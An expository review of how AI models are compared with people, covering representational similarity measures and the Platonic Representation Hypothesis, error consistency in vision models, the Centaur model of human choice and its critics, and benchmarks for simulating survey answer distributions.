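The low agreement that Ahlert and colleagues found between benchmarks reflects differences in data as well as in method. Comparing measures on the same data isolates the effect of the method, and the results vary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) measured the similarity among 78 vision models in several ways, including CKA and the overlap between nearest neighbors, and most of the measures agreed closely on the ranking.

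Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, with recordings from two frontal areas of monkeys that were judging either the color or the motion of moving dots. Different similarity measures disagreed about which networks were most similar to the recordings, and even about whether the networks beat baselines made by modifying the recordings.

The choice of models may explain part of the contrast. The 78 vision models ranged from an untrained network to large, capable ones, and almost any measure should detect such wide differences. The recurrent networks had all learned the same task and differed only in their architecture and in the function each unit applies to its input. The choice of measure matters most when a researcher is choosing among similar models, as with these recurrent networks.

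### Few inputs and many features

Two unrelated representations should score zero, but raw CKA gives them a positive score when there are few inputs and many features. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated activation patterns are nearly at right angles. Each input is then very similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to everything else. The similarity tables of two unrelated networks therefore both have large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere, and this shared pattern raises their CKA score.

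Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after a random shuffle of one system's inputs:

average CKA by chance = √(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs, and P is a representation's effective number of dimensions, which is the square of its total variance divided by the sum of its components' squared variances. The reference in the two-component example has P = 121/101, or about 1.2, because one component has most of the variance. For 1,024 inputs and independent features of equal variance, the chance level is about 0.11 when both networks have 128 features and about 0.89 when both have 8,192. Features in real networks are correlated, which lowers these figures, but greater width alone can still make a network appear more similar.

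Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calibrate similarity scores against chance. They shuffle one system's inputs many times, recompute the score each time, and set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if the score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29. There is also a debiased version of CKA, which averages zero under random shuffling.

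Searching for the best-matching layers favors deep networks, as it does in neural regression. Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of two artificial models with random numbers and reported the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. This maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2, although no layers matched in either case. To correct for this, they repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset and calibrate against the resulting maximum scores.

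### Noise and the size of the training set

The number of probes affects how accurately researchers can measure the similarity between two networks, but the similarity itself depends on the training data. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate datasets that followed the same rule but contained different random noise. They measured how well an input's nearest neighbor in one network predicts which inputs are close together in the other. They avoided CKA because it captures only correspondences that a linear transformation can express.

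For a simple linear network they derived the result exactly. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input features, and SNR the strength of the rule relative to the noise. The correlation between the two learned representations is

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) when α > 1

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) when α < 1

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the correlation is 0.36 when there are half as many examples as features, 0 when the numbers are equal, and 0.83 when there are twice as many examples. When the numbers are equal, the network has just enough freedom to fit every noisy example exactly, so its weights depend mostly on the noise, which differs between the two networks. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in nonlinear networks and in image classifiers trained with some random labels.

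Cleaner data made the networks more alike at every training-set size. This held even with more examples than features, when networks trained on clean data and those trained on noisy data made about equally large errors on new inputs. A low similarity score between two models can therefore reflect noisy training data rather than a difference in the rules they learned.

### Do capable models converge on one representation?

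Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should recover a representation of the world that produced both.

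Their mathematical argument concerns models that learn to tell observations that occur together from random pairs. In the ideal solution, the similarity between observations a and b equals

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

plus a constant. This quantity measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one description, the probabilities are the same for both, so an image model and a text model will learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and sentences don't correspond so neatly. A description may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and an image can hardly convey a belief in free speech.

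Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through vision models and the images' captions through language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbors in both models' representations. They scored each pair of models by the average share of neighbors in common, using the best-matching pair of layers. Better language models shared more neighbors with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and a perfect match is 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong or poor agreement.

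"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. It then used nearest neighbors, on the grounds that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but the theory predicts that all similarities should match, while the evidence covers only each item's closest neighbors.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models and found that calibration widened the difference between measures. After calibration, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

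The neighbor result depends in turn on the number of items. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, and even these may be only loosely related. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbors in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. When they counted the nearest 1% of items at every size, the overlap stayed stable. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine detail.

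Shi and colleagues reply that part of the fall is an effect of scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer together, which makes the test stricter. But scale can't explain all of it, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbors on the same stricter test by Koepke and colleagues. So there is good evidence that vision and language models have a real difference in fine detail.

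Koepke and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model using ImageNet photographs and long captions. Agreement between a vision model and a language model was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. As in the two-component example, the measures differed because the largest components dominated CKA, with the top three carrying 80% of the weight. RSA computed from those three alone reached 0.75, then fell to 0.55 as finer components were added. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not explain the whole gap.

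Researchers also dispute whether the contrast between neighbors and overall geometry is about distance. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that neighbor overlap records only which items are related, whereas CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. To separate the two, they compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. After calibration, more capable models shared more links, which they interpreted as convergence on a global scale. The trend weakened when they also required the lengths of the shared links or the distances to shared neighbors to match. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbor, so most of this apparently global evidence repeats the local evidence.

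Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration showed that the global trend was false. The chance level of CKA rises with the effective number of dimensions, so calibrating the best score over all layers can subtract more from larger models. This calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 among the LLaMA-1 language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 among the Pythia models. When Shi and colleagues instead compared models at a fixed depth, using the original preprocessing, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

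Even that result depends on the preprocessing. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activations before comparing models. Without that step, the trends in the BLOOMZ family at middle depth reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap. Each family contains few models, with only three sizes of LLaMA-1 in the test. The reversals are therefore better evidence that the method is fragile than that larger models diverge, and whether models converge in overall geometry remains an open question.

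A more reliable measure would still face a philosophical objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on how activations vary together cannot determine what a representation is about. If an internal state occurs in response to horses and also to cows seen in poor light, it could represent horses, with some mistakes, or correctly represent "horse or dimly lit cow". Two models could share this state and score as identical whichever reading is right.

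## Predicting the choices and errors of individual people

Researchers can also compare a model with people using behavior alone, one response at a time. For image recognition, the usual score is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020. It is the kappa between a model's and a person's right and wrong answers. Experiments on decisions and learning often have no right answer, so researchers instead measure the probability a model gave to the choice a participant made. The best-known model built to do well on this second score is Centaur, a language model that predicts choices in psychology experiments.

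### Errors on the same images

The standard test of error consistency is model-vs-human, a benchmark that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021. Its 17 experiments use images from 16 everyday categories, such as bears, bottles and clocks. Noise, inverted colors and other distortions make many of the images hard to recognize, and some are only silhouettes or sketches. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then saw a noise pattern that limits further processing in the visual cortex, and then picked a category. The benchmark computes kappa between the model and each person and averages the results. It also reports accuracy and shape bias, which is the share of decisions that follow shape rather than texture when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another.

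Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, compared the leading models with people:

| System | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
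| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Imagen is an image generator that researchers turned into a classifier. When it set the previous record of 0.31, they speculated that its generative training had made its vision more human. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the images they gave OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that has no generative training, in the same way, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.35 without retraining. Blurring the images raised it to 0.37. Generative training is therefore not needed to explain Imagen's lead.

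Blurring probably helps because the human eye and early visual system also lose fine detail, especially when an image appears only briefly. A filter based on separate measurements of human contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds gave 0.365, almost as much as the best blur. This is better evidence than the 0.38 from the learned filter, because Wolff and colleagues fitted that filter to all the benchmark's images, leaving none for testing. Since a filter changes only the network's input, the result doesn't show that the network processes the image as a person would.

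Because kappa depends on accuracy, the benchmark also limits how well a very accurate model can score. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency is 0.674, at 67% accuracy, and that the limit falls toward zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The maximum is higher than the 0.43 between people because an ideal model could match the errors that many people share, while each person also makes some errors of their own.

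A derivation in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tested 45 vision models on how people group the parts of an image, makes this clearer. When the reference is a group of people, kappa equals

κ = 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here m is 1 if the model gets an item right and 0 if it doesn't, p is the share of people who get it right, and Cov is the covariance of m and p across items. A model therefore scores well if it succeeds on items that most people get right and fails on items that most people get wrong. It doesn't have to closely resemble any one person. Kappa between pairs of the ten people in the study averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

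Current models still fall short of people on other tests. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reported values between 0.15 and 0.45 on a newer set of distorted images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), 20 models and a group of people answered questions about images. The best models reached a kappa of about 0.4 with the people's consensus answers. In the two self-paced conditions, a participant's agreement with the other participants was 0.63 and 0.51, so disagreement among people can't explain the gap there. When people saw the images only briefly, their agreement fell to 0.37 and 0.39, which leaves a much smaller gap between the best models and people.

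*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low agreement between people and networks in the original error-consistency work to large differences in their accuracy. In its own comparison of networks with monkeys, the average kappa was 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between monkeys. The original finding that networks resemble each other far more than they resemble people may therefore not hold for other tasks and reference systems.

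### Centaur and Psych-101

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wanted one model that could predict human behavior in any experiment that can be described in words. They first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments include tests of gambling, memory, category learning and planning. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text by hand, with one document per participant that gives the instructions and then the whole session, trial by trial, including the participant's choices.

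They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on the new data. They left its original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, 0.15% as many as the original. Only the participants' choices counted toward the training objective, so Centaur learned to predict what people did rather than how the instructions were worded.

The score is the negative log-likelihood. If a model gives probability p to the choice the participant made, that choice scores −ln p. The model's score is the average over all choices, and lower is better. A model that gives each of two options a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that gives every choice participants made a probability of about 64% scores 0.44.

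Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. For comparison, they used the original Llama and 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of them built by psychologists for particular kinds of task. Centaur predicted the new participants better than Llama in every experiment, and better than the specialized model in all but one. The researchers also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101:

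| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the second test, a story about magic carpets replaced one about spaceships searching for treasure. The third test added a third option to a gambling task that had offered two. Psych-101 contained no task with exactly three options, though it had some with more. The last test used problems based on the US law school admission test, and Psych-101 contained no studies of logical reasoning.

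Centaur improved on Llama each time, but its large margin over the cognitive model in the three-option task is partly due to that model's poor performance. Binz and colleagues had fitted the cognitive model to the two-option version, and it transferred poorly, scoring 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 from guessing among three options. On logical reasoning, Centaur's score of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of about 19% for each actual response, compared with 15% for Llama.

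Centaur also helped to predict response times and brain activity, which it had never trained on. People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is less certain, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for response times better than that of Llama or the cognitive models. Regressions using Centaur's activations also predicted fMRI recordings of people doing one of the gambling tasks better than regressions using Llama's. For recordings of people reading unrelated sentences, the gain over Llama was tiny and not significant at any single layer.

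The main comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each model with a single set of parameters for all participants because they wanted to predict people the models had never seen. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such models to each person and test them on that person's remaining trials. Centaur receives the participant's earlier choices before each prediction, so it can adjust to someone who is unusually cautious or tends to alternate. A cognitive model with fixed parameters can learn which option gives higher rewards, but it can't adjust to the person in the same way. A fairer test would let the cognitive models update their parameters from the same history.

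Centaur and the participants also received different inputs. In many of the original experiments, people saw pictures or had to respond to timed signals, while Centaur read a description. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) notes that Binz and colleagues never gave the text versions to people. It is therefore unclear whether people would make the same choices if they read the text instead.

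### Predicting one choice or producing a whole session

These tests measured Centaur's predictive performance, which is how well it predicts a participant's next choice given their real earlier choices. Generative performance is how closely a model's behavior resembles a person's when the model makes every choice itself, given its own earlier choices.

A reversal-learning task shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a participant chooses between two buttons 100 times. For the first 50 trials, the left button gives a reward 80% of the time and the right button 20%. The probabilities then swap without warning. The participant presses left through trial 55, realizes that something has changed, and presses right from then on.

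A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is correct on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, missing only trial 56. When it plays the game itself, it presses the same button 100 times, because rewards have no effect on its rule. Adding a small chance of switching wouldn't fix this, because the model would switch at random, and the task is meant to measure whether players adapt to the swap.

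Centaur did well on some generative tests that Binz and colleagues ran. In the horizon task, the experimenter dictates a participant's first four choices between two options, and the participant then chooses freely either once or six times. With six choices left, trying the less familiar option first makes sense because there is time to use what one learns. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points per choice, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In another task, its simulated sessions reproduced the range of learning strategies found among people, not just the average.

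Namazova and colleagues tested both kinds of performance on three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion.

On reversal learning, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less when it ran on its own. In some runs it never switched buttons, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's own behavior looked more like a normal reversal. Namazova and colleagues generated the reference data with a Rescorla–Wagner model, which keeps an estimate V of each option's value and updates it after each reward r by the rule V ← V + α(r − V), where α is the learning rate. The test therefore measured Centaur's similarity to a standard model of learning, not to people. But people and animals also switch within several trials of a reversal, so a run that never switches is unlike them too.

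The second test used the horizon task, with data from 31 people. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as the specialized model did. When it played the task on its own, however, it did not show the effect of having more choices left, and its share of good choices did not rise over the six free trials as people's did. This is hard to reconcile with the exploration that Binz and colleagues reported. Different measures may explain part of the discrepancy. Binz and colleagues looked at total reward and a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues followed the choices trial by trial, and two players can earn the same total while exploring at different times.

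The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by color, shape or number, work out the correct rule from feedback, and have to notice when it changes. A specialized model with four parameters beat Centaur at both prediction and generation. Centaur was much less accurate than people. It kept using old rules after they stopped working and abandoned correct ones more often than people did.

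Namazova and colleagues would accept a simulator that works differently from the mind. They compare the ideal to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures without modeling how proteins fold. But a researcher trying out an experiment on simulated participants needs them to produce the behavior under study, and a good predictive score doesn't show that they will.

### Choice histories and missing instructions

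A model that relied heavily on a participant's earlier choices would predict well but could behave strangely when it had to generate those choices itself. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found evidence that Centaur relies heavily on earlier choices. Much of its advantage over the cognitive models came from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. It beat those models even when the text contained no task, but did worse than them on some other tasks once the researchers removed the choice history.

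In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and changed the text in three ways. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with misleading ones. The misleading instructions were to output the letter J at every marker that precedes a choice, regardless of the rest of the text. A model that followed them would always predict J, and so would predict people badly.

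Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. When only the choices were left, it beat them on two. It did significantly worse with all three altered versions than with the original text, so the instructions and descriptions do contribute to its performance. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns.

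The results with everything but the choices removed are good evidence that patterns in the choices are enough to beat some of the cognitive models. They also show that beating those models is an easy standard to meet, since a predictor can do it without knowing what the task is.

The misleading instructions are weaker evidence about Centaur's understanding. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do next, and the rest of the text described someone who was not pressing J every time. A person asked to guess that participant's next choice would also ignore the instruction after a few trials. The first choice in each session would be a better test, because no earlier choices contradict the instruction yet.

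Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that the misleading instruction was "Please choose option A" and that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. Liu and Ding actually used a different instruction and measured the probability Centaur gave to the participants' choices, whether right or wrong. Live Science also quoted Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, who thought the study shifted the burden of proof to Centaur's defenders but did not refute the wider program, since it tested only four tasks. Centaur's developers had not responded to Live Science's questions when the article appeared.

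### Prediction without a mechanism

Other critics object to treating Centaur as a step toward a theory of the mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that it lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to a task. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that, in critics' tests, Centaur recalled far more digits than a person could and responded faster than humanly possible.

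Orr and colleagues also argue that a theory should rule out some patterns of behavior. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or longer lists of words to be easier to remember than shorter ones. Centaur's method could probably fit such data as well as it fits real data, because the method needs only a regular pattern. Its success with human data therefore does little to explain why people behave as they do and not in some other regular way.

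There is also evidence that a model can fit people's choices closely without Centaur's training. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the structure of the two-step task without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Centaur's fit on this task is therefore weak evidence that it works as people do.

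Binz and colleagues described turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step, and gave an example of how a model that only predicts could help. The example used an experiment in which people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers prompted DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the participants' choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

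As a formal model, this rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. On the Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalizes extra parameters, it scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers replaced the strict two-step rule with a weighted mixture of the two considerations, the score fell to 71.7.

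The new rule predicts as well as Centaur, and anyone can read it. The researchers used Centaur much as they would a noise ceiling, to estimate how much of the behavior was predictable and to find where the simpler rule fell short. How Centaur makes its predictions doesn't matter for this purpose. However, the researchers scored the new rule on the same data they had used to find it, so the result still needed to be tested on other people.

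In September 2026, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter et al., 2026) reported a larger test, which used Centaur in place of human participants throughout a search for theories of how people choose between products. Several of the researchers had helped to build Centaur, and Strittmatter had also worked on the critique by Namazova and colleagues. Their system starts with two simple theories. A language model designs experiments for which the theories predict different choices, Centaur makes the choices, and the system checks which theory fits those choices better. It then rewrites the weaker theory. The system ran this cycle 25 times without any human data.

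The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of people who chose an option, averaged over all pairs of options. The better theory had an error of 0.021, which corresponds to missing by about 14 percentage points. The two starting theories had errors of 0.110 and 0.161, or about 33 and 40 points. The system had found theories with an error of 0.018 when it used people instead of Centaur, but it had derived those theories from the same ten experiments.

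Jagadish and colleagues accept that Centaur's behavior differs from people's in some respects. They argue that these differences matter less in a search for theories, because the simulator only has to be right about the patterns that distinguish one theory from another. It would have to be much more accurate to estimate exactly how often people choose an option.

The task suited Centaur. It closely resembled one in Psych-101, participants received no feedback, and each choice was independent of the previous one, so the weaknesses that Namazova and colleagues had found could not arise. The starting theories were simple rules that are easy to improve on, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Centaur rather than the language model that wrote the theories. Jagadish and colleagues warn that Centaur's errors could lead the system to a theory that describes Centaur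 instead of people, and that the system could not detect this by itself. They suggest using simulated choices early in a search, then switching to human participants once the remaining theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data.

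## Matching the spread of answers in a population

Centaur predicts one person's next choice, but pollsters and many social scientists want to know about a whole group, such as what share of Americans support a policy. Benchmarks for this purpose use the share of a group that chose each answer as the reference. The model produces its own distribution of answers to the same question, and its score depends on how far apart the two distributions are.

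### Measuring the distance between two distributions

A common measure is total variation distance (TVD). If P_k is the share of people who chose option k, and Q_k is the share the model gives that option, then

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P_k − Q_k|

where the sum runs over all the options. TVD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. It is also the smallest share of the group that would have to change their answers to produce the model's distribution. If 70% of a group says yes and the model's figure is 60%, the TVD is 0.10, because one person in ten would have to switch.

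Total variation distance (TVD) ignores the order of the options, so moving someone from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as moving them to "strongly disagree". Wasserstein distance, a common alternative, also takes into account how far each answer has to move.

To get a distribution of answers from a model, researchers can show it the question with lettered options and record the probability it gives each letter as the next token, the unit of text that language models predict. They can also ask the model to state percentages, or have it answer many times as different people and count the answers.

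Asking a model to state percentages instead of answering as individuals can reverse a result. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of open models on 59 questions about economic issues from a Pew survey. Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The largest instruction-following model had an average TVD of 0.185 when it stated percentages and 0.427 when it answered as individuals. A uniform guess, which gives every option the same share, scored 0.271, so the model beat it only when stating percentages. In all three pairs, the base model was better at answering as individuals. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution, but Centaur ranked second when it answered as individuals and last when it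 stated percentages.

### Why an uninformed model can look aligned

A model that answers 50/50 to every yes-or-no question has a TVD of 0.05 from a group split 55/45 and 0.40 from a group split 90/10. It appears to represent the first group much better, though its answers use no information about either. The distances differ because the groups differ in entropy, which measures how evenly their answers are spread, from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. The first group's entropy is 0.99 and the second's is 0.47.

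In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner found this pattern in real models. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and read the answers from token probabilities.

The order and labels of the options strongly affected the answers. Every model had a substantial bias involving the letter A, whichever answer it labeled, and the bias was especially strong in small models. GPT-2 could appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too few, depending on the order of the two options in the question about sex.

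To remove this bias, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options for every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4, the model most similar to people, was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

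Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then compared the models with subgroups of the population, this time measuring distance with KL divergence. The models consistently appeared most "aligned" with the subgroups whose answers were most evenly spread. The same pattern held in opinion polls covering 60 US demographic groups and 60 countries. Santurkar and colleagues had reported in 2023 that base models were most aligned with lower-income people, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. These groups had the most even answers in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent poorly, had the least even answers.

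The alignment scores therefore gave more information about the groups than about the models, and whether an AI system should match public opinion at all is a separate question. However, the evidence comes from token probabilities, which may not capture all the information a model has about a group.

### SimBench and its zero point

SimBench, which Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, introduced, partly repairs the problem by comparing each model with a uniform guess U:

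S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and the model that always answers 50/50 scores 0 for both groups above. A model that predicts 80/20 for the group split 90/10 scores 75, because its error is a quarter of the error of a 50/50 prediction.

The formula is unstable when a group is almost evenly split. For the 55/45 group, a prediction of 65/35 is off by only 0.10 but scores −100, and for an exactly even group the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average TVD(P, U) over all the questions in a dataset. This corrects the overall score for entropy, since a uniform guess still averages zero over the dataset, but it no longer scores zero on every question, so scores for single questions can still mislead. If a dataset contained only the two example groups, the average would be 0.225, and the 50/50 model would score about 78 for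 the 55/45 group and −78 for the other.

SimBench combines 20 datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and ratings of jokes. One part of the benchmark tests predictions for broad populations and the other for specific groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, meaning its error was about 59% of that of a uniform guess. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, meaning a uniform guess would have been more accurate. The models did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes. On questions about conspiracy beliefs, manipulative personality traits and humor, even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess.

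Five leading models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when they had to predict the answers of a specific group instead of the general population. The largest drop, 9.9 points, was for groups defined by religious practice. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop on typical questions is probably smaller.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit was smaller on questions where people were more divided, and it disappeared when the entropy of their answers reached about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly 76/24. On the most divided questions, tuning made predictions worse. They explain that a base model learns to assign some probability to every answer people give, while training on human preferences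 rewards a model for concentrating on one favored answer.

SimBench's method of collecting answers may have contributed to this pattern. It uses token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for instruction-tuned ones. If the base models' token probabilities were close to uniform, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, those models would do well on divided questions and badly on consensus questions, whatever they had learned in training. When Grief-Albert and colleagues had both kinds of model answer as individuals, the instruction-tuned models' answers were much more repetitive. This supports the view that tuning reduces variety, but not SimBench's estimate of how much that reduction matters.

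### Newer models, measured in respondents

SimBench's leading models date from 2025. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 961 survey questions, all but 21 of them from SimBench. Their scores are not on SimBench's scale. They measure how many randomly chosen people would predict the population's answers as accurately as the model does:

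r = V / G

G is the model's average squared error, summed over the options. V is the average variance of one person's answer, which for a single question is Σ P_k(1 − P_k), where P_k is the share of people who choose option k. Suppose the true split is 60/40 and a model predicts 70/30. V is 0.48 and G is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the model's squared error equals the expected squared error of a random sample of V/G = 24 respondents.

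| Source of the prediction | 961 older questions | 250 new poll questions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, the best open model tested | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.7 | 34.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23.2 | 49.1 |

The best current model is therefore far more accurate than a uniform guess, but only about as accurate as a very small poll. On the older questions, using another population's real answers as the prediction was as accurate as polling 9.8 respondents, which was better than any of the open models. A tenth of the questions produced half of Claude Fable 5.2's squared error.

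Combining models hardly helped, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All 16 together were as informative as 25 respondents. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* that larger models do better on most tasks of this kind, but that progress is slower for populations that English-language web text represents poorly. This fits the results from Bang and colleagues, in which Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 79 respondents on a set of US opinion polls but only 17 each on surveys from Africa and from Latin America.

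### Surveys that a model may have memorized

Many survey results are public, so a model may have seen them in training. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited US survey, Claude Fable 5.2 matched the spread of answers as well as a sample of 345 respondents would. Bang and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the results.

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models always denied recalling the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey. These denials don't rule out that the results influenced the models' predictions, because a model may draw on data that it does not report remembering.

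The 250 new poll questions are a better check for memorization, because pollsters asked them in October and November 2026, after developers had trained all the models. The ranking of the models was almost the same as on the older questions, so memorization doesn't explain why some models beat others. The models scored higher on the new polls, but most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models predict best, so the higher scores don't show that memorization didn't inflate the older ones.

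### The people behind the totals

A model can match a group's distribution of answers perfectly and still be wrong about most people in the group. Suppose 60 of 100 people said yes, and a model predicts yes for all 40 who said no and for 20 of the 60 who said yes. The model predicts the correct total of 60 yeses, so its total variation distance (TVD) is 0, but it is right about only 20 people.

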